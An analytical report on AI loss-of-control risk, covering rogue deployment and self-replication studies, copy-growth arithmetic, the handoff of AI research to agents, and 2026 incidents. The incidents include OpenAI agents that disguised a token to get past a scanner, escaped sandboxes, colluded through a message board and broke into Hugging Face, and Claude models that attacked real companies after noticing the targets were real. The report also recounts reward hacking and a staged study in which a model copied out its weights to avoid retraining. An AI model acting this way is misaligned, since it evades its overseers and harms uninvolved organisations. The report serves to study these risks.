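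METR concluded that the agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or make one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down. To withstand an investigation, an agent would have to keep its records consistent across many systems, and a single mistake could expose it.

These findings support seeing escape as a series of steps, since an agent could plausibly start a small rogue deployment long before it could sustain a large one. But the agents mainly lacked stealth and judgement, and a new model might have both without being given any new permissions. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and planned a similar assessment for late 2026. Its finding about shutdown applies to the agents of early 2026 and may already be out of date.

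The pilot also had weaknesses as an independent check. Any company could have withdrawn silently before it approved the release of its private information. Companies could redact that information, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. But the companies had no right to approve the public report, so METR had more independence than in its earlier work with them.

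### When copies multiply faster than people remove them

An escaped model would spread only if it could make copies faster than people shut them down. Let R be the average number of new copies that each copy makes before it is shut down. After n generations, N copies become about N × Rⁿ. Over 20 generations, 100 copies would shrink to about 12 if R is 0.9 but grow to about 673 if R is 1.1.

A small change in how quickly defenders remove copies could push R above 1. Suppose each copy makes a successor every ten days on average. If defenders remove each copy after an average of nine days, R is 0.9, and if they take eleven days, R is 1.1. R could therefore cross 1 without any change in the model, for example if a hosting company cut its security staff.

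The change at R = 1 is steep in the long run but continuous over any fixed number of generations. After 20 generations, 100 copies become about 82 at R = 0.99 and 122 at R = 1.01. After 200 generations, they become about 13 and 732. Defenders who counted the copies early on might not be able to tell whether the number would shrink or grow.

Chance also matters while there are few copies. If successors arise at random and independently, the probability that one copy's line never dies out follows the same equation as the largest group's share of a random network, with R in place of the average number of links. At R = 1.1 this is again about 18%, so the line of a single escaped copy would eventually die out about four times in five. With 100 independent copies, the chance that every line dies out is less than one in a hundred million. The number of copies that escape before anyone responds therefore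 matters a great deal.

It is uncertain whether defenders could keep R below 1. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. The lowest success rate in their main series of copies was 6%. At that rate, a copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days would produce about 14 successors. Defenders would have to remove each copy within about 17 hours to bring R below 1.

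This calculation unrealistically assumes that the copy finds a suitable computer every hour. The computer has to be reachable and vulnerable, with enough GPUs (specialised processors) to run the model. If the copy found one only every 20 hours, R would fall to about 0.7, even with ten days to work. Air and colleagues think finding such computers is probably the main bottleneck, but did not test it.

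Growth would also slow as it used up vulnerable computers. If R is 3 when every suitable computer is vulnerable, it falls to 1 once two thirds of them are either taken over or secured. The share needed is 1 − 1/R, so if R starts at 1.1, defenders need to secure only about 9%. A slowly growing population might therefore be fairly easy to stop, unless its copies can rent computers with money they earn or steal.

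Defenders could also look for the large file transfers and unusual GPU activity that copying a model produces. Air and colleagues warn that both also occur routinely at companies that work with AI, and that their agents did not always copy the model in the same way. But if the copies shared a flaw, defenders who found it in one could use it against them all.

### What the replication tests leave out

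The first tests measured the parts of an escape separately. RepliBench, built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tests whether a model can obtain resources, copy weights out, install itself on new computers and stay there, but no test combines these into a complete escape. On 15 of the 20 families of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt is enough to reach that level.

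Air and colleagues report that success on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that several of the necessary abilities are improving, but only in controlled and simplified environments. AISI has not seen a model spontaneously try to replicate in its tests.

In 2025, Pan and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, could carry out the whole process of copying itself. They gave it direct access to the target computer, so it didn't have to get into one that belonged to somebody else. It succeeded 70% of the time.

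Air and colleagues added that task. They told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer, install a complete working copy of a model there and start it. The best downloadable model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 (33%) of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. A larger one, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, succeeded in 19%.

The researchers gave the same task to models available only through their developers' servers. These models could not copy their own weights, so they had to install the larger Qwen model instead. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 in 16%, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 81%. Most of this rise came from improvement in the late steps of the task rather than a sudden jump in skill across all of it. All three models gained full control of the target computer in nearly every run, but the earlier two mostly failed when they tried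 to copy the weights or get the model running.

These figures exclude refusals, which were common for some models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in a third of the rest, so its success rate is about 15% if refusals count as failures. Air and colleagues found that refusals were inconsistent. Safety training is also unreliable in a downloadable model because anyone can train it away.

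They also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In the main series, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of cooperative runs at the first stage, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If every copy made only one attempt, a chain would complete all three stages about once in a thousand tries. To leave one successor on average, a copy would need between about five and seventeen attempts, depending on the stage. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread across rented computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human stepped in after the first instruction.

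All of this happened under favourable conditions. Each target had one easily exploited weakness, no active defences, readily available login details and suitable GPUs. The agents knew which computer to attack and did not have to hide. They were also following instructions, so their success can't show whether a model would choose to escape.

Evidence about that choice comes mostly from staged situations. In one experiment that Air and colleagues describe, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents implying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took an opportunity to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test with a less obvious temptation, in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automated process periodically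 shuts parts of it down. The shutdowns make the test more realistic, but an agent could get around a routine process much more easily than an investigator who is looking for it.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative". They count RepliBench as evidence against the ability and the study by Pan and colleagues as evidence for it, and note that neither tested sustained replication against realistic obstacles. Their literature search ended in August 2025, so it missed the work of Air and colleagues, which fills part of this gap by joining the steps together. But no test so far has required a model to cover its own costs, find its own targets and survive a determined search.

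Uuk and colleagues doubt that research on the most dangerous abilities can ever be both responsible and fully realistic. Researchers can't release a replicating agent onto the internet to find out whether defenders would stop it, so estimates of R will still depend on laboratory success rates and guesses about how defenders would respond.

### What a weak system would gain by escaping

The harm from an escape depends on what else the model can do. Leike expected an escaped model to fall behind, because it would be unlikely to have the GPUs or the expertise to build better models than the leading companies. He thought it might settle into some activity that covered its computing bills, possibly crime, and that this could cause a lot of damage without necessarily being catastrophic.

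On Stix and colleagues' scale, escape would mainly increase persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt, and would add less to severity. A model that could run only mediocre frauds inside a company would be no better at fraud after escaping, but it might continue for years and on many computers. If its copies worked in separate groups with different methods, police might find it as hard to eradicate as a network of hackers, even though it was far from able to take over a country.

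Downloadable models are some evidence that losing the developer's control is not catastrophic in itself at models' current level of skill. Their developers cannot recall, monitor or retrain the copies that other people run. But those copies generally have owners who can switch them off, and a model that escaped on its own initiative would have shown an aim that most downloaded models never have. Downloadable models are therefore better evidence about the loss of the developer's safeguards than about a model that tries to survive.

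AI companies have also stopped treating replication as a major threshold on its own. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy originally required stricter safeguards for models that could replicate autonomously. The company reduced replication to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved replication into a research category, where it no longer delays releases.

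An escaped model might not stay weak, since criminals might obtain a copy and improve it. Leike also pointed out that better security makes escape harder mainly for weaker models, so those that escape will tend to be more capable and more dangerous. Air and colleagues suggest that a capable system could run on less hardware by using another model in place of its own, though the substitute might be less skilled or have different aims.

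For a weak system, escape is probably a large jump in how long it can survive but a much smaller one in how much harm it can do. A system that could already cause a catastrophe if nobody interfered would gain far more, since escape would put it beyond the control of the people best placed to interfere. But a misaligned model may have good reasons to stay with its developer. AI companies have far more computing power than it could easily rent or steal, and inside one it might be able to influence later models.

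## Is control over AI research handed over gradually or all at once?

Models at AI companies already write code, prepare training data and help test new models. A misaligned system doing this work might influence its successors without leaving its developer's computers. Its influence would depend on which parts of the research the company had delegated to it and whether people could still stop or reverse what it did.

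*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), calls this delegation the handoff. It defines the handoff as complete once AI agents develop their own successors and no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of the work. It reports that AI companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028.

### Doing the work, reviewing it and deciding

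Pistillo and colleagues divide the handoff into three components. Work execution includes writing research code, filtering training data and supplying the reward signal, which scores a model's answers during training. Review means watching agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their work. Decision-making includes choosing which questions to study and which experiments to run, and authorising costly or hard-to-reverse steps such as starting a large training run, releasing a model or weakening the oversight of agents.

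Six months earlier, Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) used "handoff" more narrowly, for humans handing over "significant decision-making power". By that definition the handoff has barely begun, because people still make the major decisions, although it is well advanced by the wider definition because agents do most of the coding.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend using a scale of six automation levels (AL) from the research group Epoch AI to measure how independently agents work. At AL0, AI plays no part in a task, and at AL1 and AL2 it gives limited help. At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), agents do large pieces of the task under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the pieces together. At AL4 ("AI leads"), an agent does most of the task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve its work. At AL5, the agent works with full autonomy.

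### Where the companies stand

Nearly all the figures on the handoff come from the companies, and each company chooses its own measures. The best-known figure, cited by Pistillo and colleagues, comes from Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of two new Claude models. Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 90% of the code the company was adding to its codebase. The figure doesn't show how much of that code mattered or how carefully anyone read it.

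The automation levels come from a second Anthropic page, *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs*. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured.

The boundary between AL3 and AL4 may make the rise to 26% look more sudden than it was. If engineers had been correcting Claude a little less often each month, many tasks could have crossed the boundary at about the same time. The average also doesn't show how the work is distributed. In a company with a hundred equal lines of research, a 26% share could mean that AI leads about a quarter of the tasks in every line, or that it leads every task in 26 of them. In the second case, AI could already be running whole projects. Pistillo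 and colleagues therefore want companies to report any line of research in which AI leads every task.

People review very little of what the agents do. Pistillo and colleagues infer from figures in OpenAI's March 2026 article on monitoring its coding agents that between 0.001% and 0.01% of the agents' recorded sessions went to human reviewers. They estimate Anthropic's rate by combining two of the company's pages. AI monitors flag about 100,000 records a week, which is one or two in every thousand, so there must be 50 to 100 million records a week. People review about 50 of them, or at most one in a million.

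These percentages count only dedicated safety reviews, so they exclude cases where an engineer reads an agent's code before using it. Most of the activity is probably routine, and nobody would learn much from reading all of it. People see only one in 2,000 of the records that a monitor has already flagged, which is more worrying. Other AI systems choose which records people see and summarise them, and Anthropic said in its August risk report that it had not extensively tested the summaries or the human reviews.

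Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting known flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American airports test baggage inspectors in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their screens. Apollo Research has run such tests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors, but no company has published a test of its human reviewers.

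Even a reviewer who notices a problem may not stop it quickly. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Pistillo and colleagues call such a delay a temporary, unintentional handoff. Such delays could grow without any change in permissions. At 50 reviews a week, a company would need nearly two years to clear 5,000 flags, though it would presumably work faster in an emergency.

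### Is handing over decisions a step change?

Pistillo and colleagues describe companies as "gradually" handing over research, but they call the handoff of decision-making a "step change" in risk. Both descriptions can be right if the work shifts gradually and the authority shifts all at once. For example, Claude's share of the code can rise from 90% to 91%, while a rule that a person must approve each new model before its release is either in force or not.

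Suppose an agent prepares everything for a large training run, but a manager must approve the run before it starts. If the company drops the approval rule, the agent's work stays the same, but a bad proposal now takes effect without anyone else agreeing to it. Like the clerk who can add suppliers and then gains permission to pay them, the agent now has the last permission it needed to act alone.

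Companies can hand over many other decisions gradually, for example by letting an agent spend 100 hours of processor time on its own experiments, then 1,000, then 10,000. Pistillo and colleagues themselves propose tracking how much computing power agents can use at their own discretion, which can increase by small amounts. They also describe an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people did little except set the overall direction. "Step change" therefore describes certain approvals better than it describes decision-making as a whole.

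A company could permanently reserve those approvals for people. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a list that includes large training runs, releases, reductions in oversight and the choice of which saved version of a model to develop further. Anthropic has said in documents for its stock market listing that it is considering human approval for "certain decisions", but has not said which.

Authority can also move to agents without anyone formally granting it. A manager who spends ten hours a week on approvals can give an hour to each of ten proposals. If agents send her 400, she has a minute and a half for each. She can still refuse any of them, but she depends on the agents to tell her what she is approving and why. Economists call her right to refuse formal authority, and distinguish it from real authority, which lies with whoever effectively makes the choice.

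There is some evidence that people defer to agents in this way. Anthropic has acknowledged that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Pistillo and colleagues also cite a trial in which researchers secretly told each participant's AI agent to favour one option. The participants chose that option 86% of the time. The agent's effect is the difference between that figure and how often they would have chosen the same option without it.

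Planted flaws could also measure how much real authority managers have lost. If managers rejected 90% of deliberately bad proposals one year, 60% the next and 20% the year after, most of their control would have passed to the agents while the approval rule stayed in place. Abolishing the rule at that point would change little on an ordinary day. It would matter most in an emergency, because a manager who was warned about a particular proposal could no longer refuse it.

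### Why companies want to remove the last human steps

A process can go only as fast as its slow parts allow. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967, and people now apply Amdahl's law to AI research. Let f be the share of the work that AI does, measured by how long that work used to take, and suppose that AI does it 100 times faster. If the tasks follow one after another and people work at their old speed, then

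overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/100).

| Share of the work AI does | Overall speed-up | Share of the remaining time that people's work takes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 99% |
| 90% | 9 | 92% |
| 99% | 50 | 50% |
| 100% | 100 | 0% |

Raising the share of tasks handed over from 90% to 99% makes the process more than five times faster, and handing over the last 1% doubles its speed again. A company therefore has more to gain from each further step. The last tasks left are likely to be the reviews and approvals that keep people in control, and competition could push the company to hand these over quickly even if the earlier steps took years.

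The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic also says that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. If so, making Claude infinitely fast would make a session only 1.25 times as fast, while eliminating the wait would make it five times as fast. The waiting slows the company less than it slows each session, because an engineer can run several sessions at once.

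The law gives an upper limit only if the slow tasks are strictly necessary. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, notes that if work other than coding were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise code output only up to a limit. A commenter replied that if the other work had taken half of engineers' time, output could at most double. But Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Either the other work sped up too, or much of the new code is worth less than the old. Other METR researchers disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

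How fast AI does research, or how much of it, is a poor measure of how much control it has. If AI did 99% of the research, a person who had to approve each training run could still stop it. An agent that did only 1% of the work could have far more influence if its job was to score the safety tests. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has imagined a future in which people still set the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. The danger in such a company would be that those 100 people had very little time for each decision.

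### When progress starts to sustain itself

AI research could have another threshold, at which progress speeds up without more researchers or computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a company needs less computing power to train an AI system to a given level of capability.

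Let E be the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, with staff and computing power held fixed. It has two parts:

E = effect of past discoveries on new ones + effect of better AI on research.

The first part is usually well below 1, because discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. The second part, the feedback from AI, is how much efficiency gains improve AI multiplied by how much improvements in AI speed up research. Progress accelerates on its own if E is greater than 1.

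If E stays constant, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. The tenth then takes about 42 months at E = 0.8 and less than four at E = 1.2. Close to the threshold of E = 1, the tenth doubling takes 12.8 months at 0.99 and 11.3 at 1.01. A company might therefore not notice when it crossed this threshold, even though, like the threshold for escaped copies, it matters a great deal in the long run.

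Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI companies are with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Efficiency has grown roughly in line with research effort, so a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort to keep the pace from falling, which means each point would have to add about 15%.

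Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times faster with Claude Mythos Preview. A comparable model scored 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released with its first coding agent, when the benefit was close to zero. A 9% gain per point compounds to about a fourfold speedup over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain further below the threshold. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

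A later survey shows how uncertain this is. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what employees had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, a doubling would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points higher. But the survey was informal, and employee productivity is only one part of research effort. METR (2026) had also warned, in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

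An acceleration could also stop soon after it started, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If two stages of training use equal amounts of computing power and AI makes one of them need almost none, overall efficiency only doubles, and further progress depends on the other stage. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency. Research also requires experiments, which use a lot of computing power that better ideas may not replace. In an interview that Pistillo and colleagues cite, the AI researcher Noam Brown guessed that one company employing all the world's most brilliant people, but with a hundredth of the computing power, would probably make less progress than is being made today.

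AI research could enter a self-sustaining acceleration without a complete handoff, because AI could greatly speed up the work while people still made every major decision. A complete handoff might also fail to produce such an acceleration, if the difficulty of new discoveries grew faster than the AI's abilities. A government that monitored only the pace of progress, or only who makes the decisions, could therefore miss a major change in the other.

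### What METR found at Anthropic

The main independent evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had access to internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

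The estimate is based largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up at the time of the assessment, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

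Whether this progress looks like a jump depends on which models one counts. Mowshowitz allows in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single leap at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace. But he thinks this explanation fails when the models Anthropic has kept internal are included, and that the pace itself has increased. Outsiders who see only the released models might mistake a steady acceleration for a sudden jump.

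Better tools could make research permanently twice as fast without making it any faster after that, so a doubled pace does not show that progress sustains itself. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but readers cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff disagreed with one another on some points. METR's assessment is also not fully independent of the economic model, since Cunningham and one of his co-authors worked on both.

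Anthropic itself has been more cautious, saying in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company estimated a factor just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The gap between these estimates and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements, so they can't establish whether the company's research speed had doubled.

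In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster, and that he promised a report from the company within weeks.

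### Could a misaligned system pass on its aims?

Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent helps build a more capable successor that is also misaligned, and the successor does the same. They suggest that the agent could tamper with training data, corrupt the reward signal, slow alignment research or sabotage the tests meant to detect misalignment. The agent would not need a decisive strategic advantage or an escape to do any of this.

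The more an agent tried to pass on to its successor, the more access it would need. It would need the least to do poor alignment work and leave existing faults in place, which requires only a research task whose results are hard to check. To hide a successor's faults, it would need to influence the tests or the summaries that people read. To give the successor particular aims, it would need to alter enough of the training to change the finished model, and the alteration would have to survive later training and any checks on the data.

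Agents already have some of this access. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI systems generate and filter training data, supply reward signals, create test environments and analyse the results. But an agent that can propose a change to the data may not be able to put that change into the final training run. The companies have not published enough about their agents' permissions for outsiders to tell whether agents can do this.

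There is less evidence that an agent could use this access successfully. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a misaligned model, Hacker-Opus, and standard alignment tests failed to distinguish it from the company's ordinary models. A misaligned successor might therefore pass its tests, but the result doesn't show that an AI could create one covertly, since people built Hacker-Opus and didn't need to hide their work. METR's finding that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments doesn't show this either. Pistillo and colleagues describe no case in which a model changed its successor's aims.

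Pistillo and colleagues stress that nobody can reliably train a model to have the aims they want. A misaligned agent trying to pass on its own aims would also face this problem, and might produce a successor that wanted something else. Leaving the successor misaligned in some uncontrolled way would be easier, but the agent would have less to gain, because the successor might have no interest in helping it. Either result could be dangerous for the developer.

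The cycle also has to continue through every generation of models. If an agent's aims had an independent 50% chance of passing to each new model, they would last through five generations about 3% of the time. At 90%, they would last about 59% of the time. The chance might rise as the models became more skilful, or fall as people improved their checks. A fault in the company's training methods could also make each new model misaligned without any sabotage, and the result would look much the same from outside.

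Companies could interrupt the process by stopping the agents that prepare training data from also writing or scoring the tests, and by using different models for the two jobs. But Pistillo and colleagues note that even separate monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, or collude with them. People could also keep deciding which saved version of a model to build on, and could check a sample of the data themselves. They could plant sabotage to see whether anyone catches it. If they discovered real tampering, they could go back to a version from before it began, provided they had kept one.

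All of these measures take time, and a faster company has less of it. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026. If investigators had needed four months to discover tampered data, Anthropic could have trained all three models on it by then.

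## What AI agents did with wider opportunities in 2025 and 2026

Between April and July 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic gained access nobody meant to give them and used it to break into other organisations' computers. Pistillo and colleagues call the year's incidents the first real-world series of bounded losses of control, and note that all of them began inside AI companies. Bounded loss of control is the middle category on the scale of Stix and colleagues, and it starts at about $1.4 billion in harm. The harm that OpenAI and Anthropic describe looks far smaller, so the label may overstate the damage.

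### The long-running model at OpenAI

On another task, OpenAI asked the model that had left its sandbox to post on GitHub to solve a problem. The model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to recover them from the system that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login token, so the model disguised the token. According to OpenAI, the model wrote openly, both to its user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get round the scanner.

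In both cases the model kept looking for ways past limits OpenAI had set, and OpenAI noticed through its monitoring. OpenAI describes no motive beyond finishing the task. It found that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop every program it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. The same command could have been serious on a hospital's servers. The replay is therefore better evidence about the limited access OpenAI restored than about wider access.

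On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. The same day, its investigators found evidence that agents in its research environment had broken into Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. To measure the models' full skill, OpenAI switched off safeguards it uses in its products and relied on isolation instead. Each agent was supposed to work in its own sandbox, cut off from the internet and other agents. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal store, and many shared the same login.

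Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart could leave notes for one another in the store without breaking into anything. The store also had previously unknown flaws that they could use to reach the internet.

OpenAI traces the behaviour to 8 May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files the agent couldn't open. It tried to get out through the store and failed. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note in the store asking for the file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet, and on 26 June they gained administrator control of it.

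A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, saw that agents were using the store as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the shared login from new work, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board and found another way onto the internet.

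OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

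On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face logins that people had left exposed online, and it posted them to the board. The next day it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. According to OpenAI, in under 13 hours the agents went from running commands on a single machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private collections of code.

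Hugging Face discovered the attack itself, shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI discovered that it was responsible after an alarm on 19 July about different activity, in which agents were gaining control of part of OpenAI's research systems.

### Why the agents attacked

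OpenAI classes the attack as reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended, and says the agents were looking for solutions online. METR disagrees slightly and thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a scorer would judge their flags. They hardly needed to steal the flags, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to calculate them. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to read their records and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way.

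OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated. Instead, they broke into a company to get around the check they thought was there. Underestimating their chances led them to seek far more access than they needed.

A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. METR's evidence is less reassuring. It shows that the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. Some also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

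METR's counts of messages are more reliable than its account of motives. Its team spent only six days at OpenAI and had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in that analysis but could not rule them out. OpenAI also set the period that the investigation covered and could redact private information, though METR says the report notes any other important removals.

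Tasks that agents could not solve were a large part of the cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these were impossible. These 198 were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Training had also encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI found that agents sometimes received a reward after breaking out of a task's limits, and that the rate of such attempts rose during training. The main model in the attack had trained while the earlier message board and the route to the internet were open. METR's investigation did not cover training, so it provides no independent check on this explanation. The Decoder reports that METR would like investigators to be able to test how the behaviour changes when parts of the training data are removed.

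OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Each of the three was fairly common in its research environment by July. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to be persistent.

### Anthropic's models and the open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, three organisations in all. Each run was a hacking exercise in a fictional setting, built by an outside company, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet connection, but it had one because of a misunderstanding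 between Anthropic and Irregular.

In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, so it attacked the real one, obtaining login details and access to several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, and it carried on.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from that system to get further into the company's network. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet connection was real, but it then decided that the connection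 was simulated, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

In the remaining run, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped later, when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic saw no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and attributes their behavior mainly to a false belief about where they were. This explanation fits Mythos 5 well but Opus 4.7 less well. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 continued because it assumed the real company was part of the exercise, but Anthropic describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

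The newest of the three models behaved best, and Anthropic cautiously suggests that more advanced models may respond better when they realise that a target is real. But each model faced a different exercise, and two appear in only one run each. The research model also stopped only after it broke in.

The earliest incidents dated from April, but nobody at Anthropic noticed them until late July. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything either. Claude had used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

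Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor guide to how often these models would attack a real target if they came across one, since most of the runs probably never gave them the chance. In a much smaller set of 122 runs with live internet access, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in ten of the runs (about 8%).

### Small failures did come first

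The events at OpenAI fit Barak's prediction of increasingly large failures well. Agents first failed to reach a file, then left notes, got onto the internet, took control of the store, crashed it and finally broke into another company. The events of 19 July partly resembled the failed data-centre takeover that Kokotajlo had not expected, since agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's servers before staff shut them out. But as far as investigators can tell, the agents in these tests were trying to get a better score rather than power over the company.

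In response to the failures, OpenAI stopped using the main model and its derivatives and began rebuilding its research environment with several independent barriers. Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. People who hold the gradual view expect early failures to help in this way, by prompting other companies to look for the same problem.

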